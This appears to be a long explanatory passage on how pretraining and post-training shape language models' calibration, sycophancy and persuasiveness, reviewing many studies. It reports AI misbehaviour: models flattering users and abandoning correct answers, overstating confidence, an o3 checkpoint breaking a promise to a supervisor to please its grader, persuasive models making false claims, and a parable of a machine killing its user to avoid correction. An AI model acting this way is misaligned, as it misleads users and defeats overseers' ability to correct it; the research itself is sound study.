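Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80 per cent confidence and 60 of them are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To summarise such gaps, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) · |accuracy − confidence|

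The sum runs over the bins, *n* is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total number of answers. If the model also gives 100 answers with 60 per cent confidence and 60 of those are right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE is half of 20, or 10 points.

A low ECE does not make confidence informative. A model that guesses on four-option questions and always reports 25 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help a user decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 100 answers at 80 per cent confidence score 0.28,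 but would have scored a better 0.24 at 60 per cent.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by looking at the probabilities it gives to its answers, or by asking it to state its confidence as a percentage or in words. A model that is well calibrated on one of these measures may not be on another.

### What base models learn about their own accuracy

Early evidence linked calibration to scale. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the option letters. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and solved examples in the prompt improved it further. It also depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest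 model chose that option too rarely and was less well calibrated.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also suggested that calibration may improve with scale. It reported that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with only 55 per cent for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability. But the two models differ in more than size.

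Chatbots usually answer in sentences, and different sentences can mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If 35 of the 50 samples meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70 per cent. The researchers ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and size made no significant difference.

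They explain this through the pretraining loss. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, a model gives one answer a probability of 80 per cent, but that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The model's average loss is −0.6 ln 0.8 − 0.4 ln 0.2, or about 0.78. Lowering the probability to 60 per cent would cut the loss to 0.67. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

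Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. As expected, base models became underconfident when they reasoned through school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples gave a different one. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only parts of their explanation, and they leave open whether a similar process could teach models to state their confidence.

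Their finding about size is compatible with the earlier one. Choosing a letter requires a model to handle the multiple-choice format as well as the question, and this may be harder for small models, as Hu and Frank found with other task demands.

### The loss after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known example of post-training harming calibration. The base model's probabilities generally matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions, but the post-trained model's matched much less well. The two versions did equally well on exams on average, so post-training had not made GPT-4 less knowledgeable.

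Newer open models show the same loss. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The figures below are for answer probabilities and appear to cover only the answer each model chose.

| Model | ECE, base (points) | ECE, tuned (points) | Wrong answers, tuned (%) |
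|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

The larger model in each family lost less calibration, mostly because it made fewer mistakes. A model that gives every answer 100 per cent confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. After tuning, ECE is close to the error rate in both Gemma models and a little over half of it in both Llama models, whatever their size.

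These models date from 2024 and 2025, and outside researchers can't test the unreleased base versions of the leading companies' newest chat models.

Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest that preference optimisation is a major cause of poor calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B, and the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions. Unlike DPO, SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which penalises overconfidence.

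But SFT can also harm calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that calibration improved with more pretraining but usually worsened with more steps of instruction tuning. The paper suggests that small instruction datasets are the cause, and that larger and more varied ones might help. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that tuned models were overconfident on MMLU regardless of their instruction data. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

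Information about how likely an answer is to be right often survives post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Temperature divides the log-odds between answers, so with two options, this setting turns a probability of 95 per cent into about 76 per cent. The probabilities become less extreme, but the options stay in the same order. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the base model to correct its tuned version's confidence, without changing any parameters.

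### Stated confidence is worse from the start

Base models' stated confidence is much less well calibrated than their probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each of the four options in turn and asked for their confidence in it as a percentage. The base models' average ECE was 39 points, and tuning raised it to 61. Since three of the four options are always wrong, a model that always answered "100%" would have an ECE of 75. When models instead chose from seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", tuning raised the average from 34 to 50 points. Solved examples might have helped the base models. Still, this evidence suggests that pretraining gives a model useful probabilities without teaching it to report them, and that post-training makes its reports worse.

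Part of the problem is that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Moving the same answer from the assistant's message to the user's lowered stated confidence by 18 points on the percentage scale and 27 on the scale of phrases. It also lowered the expected calibration error by 18 and 26 points, respectively. Any drop in confidence would have produced some of that improvement, because most of the options were wrong.

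Kadavath and colleagues had already shown that training can produce a better estimate. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, it separated trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.86. The skill transferred only partly to programming tasks, where the AUC was 0.69. Adding programming and other tasks to the training raised that to 0.88.

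### Why preference training discourages doubt

People who compare answers may dislike hedges, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score hedged answers lower. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model on 30 common openings for answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Some openings were plain, some confident ("I'm certain it's") and some hedged ("I think it's"). Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

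The preference data behind the reward model showed a much smaller bias, with hedges in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters did not simply favour confident wording. Some of the bias against hedging may be reasonable, because hedged answers are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models to express their certainty, 53 per cent of the confident answers were right, compared with 32 per cent of the hedged ones.

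The chat models' wording therefore gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but nearly half of their confident answers were wrong. Unless asked, they said how sure they were in only about 5 per cent of answers. When asked to express either certainty or doubt, the base and SFT versions of GPT-3 more often expressed doubt, while the RLHF version more often expressed certainty.

Users treat plain answers much like confident ones. In a trivia game, people relied on an AI's plain answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on its confident ones. When it hedged, they looked up the answer about 90 per cent of the time. In another version, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Players then made the right choice in only 86 per cent of the later rounds, although the AI's wording was now reliable. When the AI had instead needlessly hedged five right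 answers in the early rounds, players later made the right choice 98 per cent of the time.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would get a higher reward for sounding confident about a wrong answer. It added different confidence scores to two copies of the same answer. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10, and the other had a score from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even when the answer had lost the original comparison.

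The effect on trained models was less consistent. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but PPO lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four of six tests when the model answered directly. The training prompts had not asked for confidence, so the reward model's bias had little chance to take effect. When the researchers asked for confidence in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, PPO raised the ECE on five of the six tests. The AUC was at most 0.52, so stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

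One remedy was to score the answer without its confidence statement, then adjust the reward:

reward = *S* + 2(*S* − *A*)(*q* − 0.5)

Here *S* is the reward model's score, *A* is a running average of recent scores and *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 0, an answer that scores 1 gets a reward of 1.8 when stated with 90 per cent confidence and 0.2 when stated with 10 per cent. An answer that scores −1 gets −1.8 and −0.2, so the model does better to state low confidence when its answer is poor. On a common-sense test, the Llama model's ECE fell from 20.8 points after SFT to 4.6 after this training. Its AUC stayed at about 0.58, so it had mainly learned a better overall level of confidence.

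Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues confirm that newer tuned models still overstate their confidence. They did not test reward models, so their experiments do not show whether the proposed cause is correct.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Even unbiased raters would not solve the problem if developers also train models to do well on tests that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares models to students in an exam. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing, and nothing by answering "I don't know". If two models know the same facts, the one that always guesses will therefore score higher than the one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. In the paper's first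 example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks rather than add more tests for invented facts. If a wrong answer lost one point, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Their argument explains why developers have an incentive to train models to guess, but they do not measure how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from that incentive.

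Good calibration alone would not stop a base model from inventing facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the analysis predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model could give each possible date a low probability and still produce one. The user benefits from that low confidence only if the model says "I don't know".

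### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, found that ordinary training for correct answers harmed calibration, and that adding a Brier score for the stated confidence improved it. The reward is

*R* = *o* − (*q* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one earns −1. Suppose the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.20 if it claims 100 per cent confidence, 0.32 if it claims 80 and 0.36 if it claims 60, so the accurate claim pays best. Under a reward for correctness alone, all three claims would earn 0.60. Accuracy still matters, because a model that reports its true chance of success *p* earns *p*² on average.

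*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty needs a limit. With an unlimited penalty, such as the logarithmic one, a model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence than by risking a large loss on a real attempt. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that the Brier version also has a weakness, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with zero confidence. The paper proposes a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

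Later experiments support the basic method. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models under several rewards. Models rewarded only for correctness were overconfident, while those trained with Brier-type rewards generally stated well-calibrated confidence. The main exception was a Qwen3 model that often failed to follow the answer format on one dataset. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to the confidence a model states in its reasoning.

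The Brier term may not be essential. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards that compare confidence across questions at set tolerances for error, and reports that with these rewards in place, removing the Brier term had little effect or even helped.

The confidence values a model already tends to give can limit what this training achieves. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can learn only from values that appear in its own sampled answers. If almost every answer gives "95%", training can rarely reward "40%".

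These methods also train a model to state its confidence as a number, which most users never ask for. The training may not carry over to ordinary replies, where the model would need to say "probably" when the answer is doubtful and leave it out when it isn't. To test this, researchers could ask the trained models everyday questions without mentioning confidence, and compare how often they hedge their right and wrong answers.

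## Flattery, politeness and persuasion

Suppose the student finishes the late essay, shows it to the chatbot and asks, "I think this is my best work. Is the argument clear?" If the argument is unclear, the chatbot can say so bluntly, praise the essay anyway, or point out the problem tactfully. Even a well-calibrated model may praise the essay, because its response depends on how much weight it gives to the student's feelings. If the company running the chatbot has told it to sell tutoring, the chatbot may also try to persuade the student to buy it.

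### Early tests of sycophancy

In one of the first large tests of sycophancy, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks for the model's view on politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models agreed with the user more often. Large pretrained models already did this before RLHF, which neither strengthened nor removed the tendency, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. These results did not support the usual explanation for sycophancy, which is that people like agreement, so preference optimisation on their ratings teaches a model to agree, just as it may teach it to avoid hedging.

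Later tests gave conflicting results. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) also found more sycophancy in larger models, in Google's PaLM family. Instruction tuning increased it further, and the tuned 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26 per cent more often than its base version. But in 2023 a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist reran the questions about language research with OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

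A base model predicts how a text continues, and a page that opens with a conservative's life story probably goes on to express conservative opinions. A base model that repeats a user's opinion may therefore be continuing the text rather than flattering the user. After post-training, the model answers as a separate speaker, so repeating the user's opinion becomes flattery.

### What human ratings reward

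In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chat assistants they tested. When a user answered it with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

To find out whether human ratings encourage this, they took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted this formula to people's choices:

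*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

For each feature, φ is 1 if reply A has more of it, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how much the feature matters when the others stay the same, and σ turns the total into a probability. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful replies.

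Reward models trained on such choices can learn the same bias. The one used for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply higher than a brief correction of the user's mistake 95 per cent of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The tests were difficult because Sharma and colleagues had used a related reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts.

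Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies, those replies repeated users' mistakes less often. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this training began, so the researchers concluded that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed.

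*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the Anthropic data and two other collections. On average, preferred replies were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Raters who favor agreement with a correct user are not rewarding sycophancy, but a model trained on their ratings might still learn to agree with everyone.

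### Comparing training stages

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families at every stage, using three measures of sycophancy:

- Giving way: how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user argues against it.
- Opinions: how often it sides with the user's stated beliefs, using questions from Perez and colleagues.
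- Advice: how often it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Base (%) | SFT (%) | Preference optimisation (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Giving way | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Giving way | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
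| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. It raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models' scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference optimisation.

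The later stages mattered more than that percentage suggests. On the opinion questions, DPO raised Tülu 3's score from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent, roughly halving how often the model disagreed with users. Olmo 3's largest increase on those questions came even later, during its final reinforcement learning.

The advice test is the strongest evidence that SFT matters. Scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base and SFT models, then changed by no more than about 4 points at any later stage. But sympathy counts towards this score, so part of the increase may reflect politeness. Yang and colleagues also found that in two of the three model families, SFT data activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy about as strongly as preference data did. There was far more SFT data, so the models had more opportunity to learn sycophancy from it, though this evidence is only correlational.

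The high scores of the base models on giving way seem to conflict with the results of Yao and colleagues, who tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. They point out that how often a model changes its answer depends on both the influence of the user's claim and how firmly the model held its answer. They measure a model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the one the user suggests, and define

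push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested answer 20 per cent. The log of the ratio between these probabilities is ln 3, or about 1.1. For a post-trained model that gives the two answers 90 and 2 per cent, the log ratio is about 3.8. A suggestion that lowers both log ratios by 2 changes only the base model's answer, although it influences both models equally.

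Using this measure, they found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable person. Post-training changed the strength of these effects and made models hold their answers more firmly. When a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept it, but every post-trained model gave way more often than its base model, even when the two had been equally certain. If the user named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as doubtful ones, so they were complying with the user rather than weighing the evidence.

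The two studies may differ because they used different objections. The users in Yang and colleagues' test gave arguments and cited sources, so the base models may have been deferring to claims in the prompt. This doesn't explain every conflicting result, because a third team found that small base models changed their answers about half the time when challenged without arguments or sources. Some of these changes may have been random. To control for this, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares challenges with neutral filler messages.

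### How neutral training data can increase sycophancy

DPO had a much larger effect on Olmo 3 in another test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the model changed its answer when a user said it was wrong. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning.

Human raters cannot be directly responsible for the sycophancy that DPO added to Olmo 3, because most of the DPO pairs match a large model's reply with a small model's, and a GPT model judged others. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched the data for signs of sycophancy and found none. Yet training on only the pairs from the large and small models made Olmo 3 more sycophantic than the original DPO version. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the original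 increase in sycophancy.

This probably happens because DPO makes a model more like the larger model that wrote the preferred replies and less like the one that wrote the rejected replies. If the larger model gives way more often when users disagree, the trained model can become more likely to do so too, even if nobody disagrees in the training conversations. The ratio between the two models' rates of giving way predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. Preference optimisation can therefore increase sycophancy even if no rater prefers flattery.

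### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April, which reduced much of the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

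The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The results of its standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

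OpenAI says that each such update "involves new post-training", so a model's tone can change sharply without the model getting larger. This case is not enough to identify which part of post-training was responsible, because the update combined several changes, including ones involving memory and newer data.

### How people balance honesty and kindness

People often avoid both bluntness and flattery. Someone who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five might call it "not amazing". Yoon and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical model of such choices, in which a speaker weighs informing, kindness and self-presentation. The value of a remark *u* is

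*U* = ω₁ ln *P*(*s* | *u*) + ω₂ E[*V*(*s*) | *u*] + ω₃ ln *P*(φ | *u*)

The first term measures informativeness and is high if the remark leads the listener to infer *s*, the speaker's true opinion in stars. The second measures kindness and is the number of stars the listener will expect after hearing the remark. The third measures self-presentation and is high if the listener will infer φ, the balance the speaker wants to appear to strike, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The three ω values are the weights of these terms. The speaker chooses each remark with probability proportional to exp(α*U*), so a higher α makes the best remark more likely.

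Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and α is 3. The first three columns of numbers in this example are invented:

| Remark about a one-star cake | Chance listener infers one star | Stars listener expects | Chance listener infers intended balance | *U* | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.10 | −0.98 | 10% |
| "not amazing" | 0.30 | 2.2 | 0.50 | −0.27 | 88% |
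| "amazing" | 0.01 | 4.8 | 0.10 | −1.57 | 2% |

Without the third term, "terrible" would score slightly higher than "not amazing", so the speaker chooses the vaguer remark mainly to seem both honest and kind. In the original experiment, people trying to be both honest and kind also used more indirect remarks about bad work.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models similar situations with eight possible remarks and estimated from their choices how much weight the models placed on competing values. The researchers trained two starting models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on two preference datasets with two methods, DPO and PPO, in eight training runs.

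The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher weight on informing than training on Anthropic's data, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. Qwen put more weight on informing and less on self-presentation than Llama did, and this difference remained after both were trained on the same data.

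Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the preference data or training method. However, both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the differences could have come from their developers' post-training. Other work they cite traced biases in reward models to the underlying pretrained models.

They also tested commercial language models with different instructions. When told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, the models put little weight on informing and a lot on appearing kind, a pattern the researchers link to sycophancy. These priorities shifted more than people's did under similar instructions. But choosing among eight remarks is a narrow test of politeness. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) points out that cognitive models of politeness mostly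 explain choices among a few fixed phrases, while people use many more strategies when they speak freely.

### The cost of training for warmth

Developers often train chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this training makes chatbots less accurate. The researchers had replies from real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style, meant to keep the same content, and used SFT to train five chat models on them. The training set was small, with 3,667 pairs of messages according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

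Training for warmth raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points across questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. When the user stated a false belief, the increase was 11 points. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm model sympathised and agreed. Error rates rose by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, compared with 7.4 for questions with no personal context.

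Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so SFT alone did not cause the errors. The warm models also kept most of their general ability. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Asking for warmth in the prompt, instead of training for it, also led to more errors, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

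The researchers suggest that friendly language and a reluctance to contradict people go together in human writing. If so, models may learn the association in pretraining, and a little SFT for warmth could bring out both. But the warm style also included validating language, so the training may have more directly taught the models to agree. Either way, the experiment shows that post-training can increase sycophancy without preference data.

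### Pleasing the grader

A model trained with reinforcement learning may also learn to please its grader, the program or model that scores its answers. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated pleasing the grader from doing what the developers want by changing what a model believed about each. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and those for the other copy said the reverse.

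The researchers applied this method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then has to break the promise to finish its work. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing (%) | Believes grader rewards honesty (%) |
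|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In 14 coding tests, the researchers also used harmless style differences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results.

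This is strong evidence that more reinforcement learning can change whom a model tries to please. It does not show that o3 became more sycophantic towards users, because the tests mostly involved coding. The researchers note that a model could reason about its grader in coding tasks but rely on cues about user satisfaction in ordinary chat.

### Whether larger models are more persuasive

Most persuasion studies test a skill, not a disposition, because researchers tell the model to persuade people and measure how far their opinions move.

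*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages, written by 24 models on ten US political issues, on 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model can do both, making it larger may add little to the persuasiveness of a single message.

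A conversation gives a model more chances to respond to someone's doubts than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and at least a third of its effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversation.

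Hackenburg and colleagues gave a group of open models the same chat training to isolate the effect of scale. They measured scale as pretraining computation, which combines model size with the amount of training text. In this group, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 percentage points to a model's effect on opinions. Across all models, it added 1.59 points, or about half a point for each doubling. Models that developers had post-trained in their own ways showed no reliable trend with scale.

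### What makes models more persuasive, and less accurate

Post-training and prompting could matter more than a tenfold increase in scale. The table shows how several changes affected both persuasion and the share of factual claims that were accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.5 |
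| Reward model picks replies for open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Prompt to give facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |

At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in pretraining computation, matching the gain between the two GPT-4o versions would take about 160 times more computation. The comparison assumes that the versions differed only in post-training. Outside researchers cannot check this assumption, but it fits OpenAI's description of how it updates the model.

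Hackenburg and colleagues count their reward model as post-training, but it did not change the persuading model. They trained the reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and at each turn it picked the best of at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Someone with a small open model could therefore match a leading commercial one without any new pretraining. The average gain was only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already heavily post-trained.

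Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. The best of the eight prompts was an instruction to provide facts and evidence, which was 27 per cent more persuasive than an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on storytelling or moral values worked less well. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion.

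When models made more claims, they often made more false ones. Only 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was prompted to give facts, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. But among models with the same chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so accuracy does not have to fall as models become more persuasive. The false claims also did not seem to be what changed people's minds. When told to make up information, Llama 3.1 405B made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

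## Does the split show where alignment work should go?

Many of the results so far fit a simple division, in which pretraining teaches a model to understand people and post-training settles how it treats them. This division suggests an argument about where alignment researchers should work:

1. The ability to grasp what people mean comes mostly from pretraining and grows with scale.
2. Post-training largely determines what a model does with that ability.
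3. Work on a behaviour should go into the stage that determines it.

Alignment work on communication should therefore centre on post-training.

On this view, developers who want a chatbot to give the student honest feedback on an unclear essay should change the post-training examples and rewards, not the pretraining text.

### The genie that understands but does not care

The idea that a machine could understand people without caring about them is older than chatbots. In one argument about superintelligence from the early 2010s, a person asks a genie to fulfil their values and gets a disaster. A genie that can grant any wish should be clever enough to understand this one, and there is no reason to think it hates the person. That leaves the possibility that it knows what the person meant but has a different goal.

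An earlier parable, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, describes a machine that steers the future towards whatever its user specifies. The machine has a regret button, and it makes any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. In one scene, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it. That future satisfies the specification because nobody pressed the button.

Critics replied that a machine too confused to understand "make people happy" would also be too confused to be dangerous. If it did understand, people could tell it to do what they mean. The answer was that programmers have to give the system a goal at the start, before it is clever enough to interpret "what people mean", so it ends up with whatever goal their imperfect description picks out. It may later become clever enough to see their mistake, but it will have no reason to correct it.

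Language models learn a great deal about human wishes from text before developers train them to act as assistants. Some people conclude that the genie argument does not apply to them, because it assumed a goal written by hand, whereas post-training can build on ideas such as honesty that a model has already learned. Defenders reply that the argument always assumed the system would understand human values, so a model's understanding of them cannot refute it.

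The defenders are right about the logic, but the genie argument shows only that a system can have good understanding without good conduct, not that it will. Sycophancy is a mild example, as when Claude 1.3 gave up correct answers because a user doubted them. The argument also has no bearing on the second premise, which is about which stage of a language model's training is responsible.

### Does understanding come mostly from pretraining?

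The strongest evidence for this comes from implied answers such as "I have to work". Recent base models interpret most of these correctly without examples.

Post-training may still teach some of the skill, as the comparison of Cohere's two models suggested. Too few researchers have compared base and tuned models on irony, sarcasm and humour for us to know where those skills come from.

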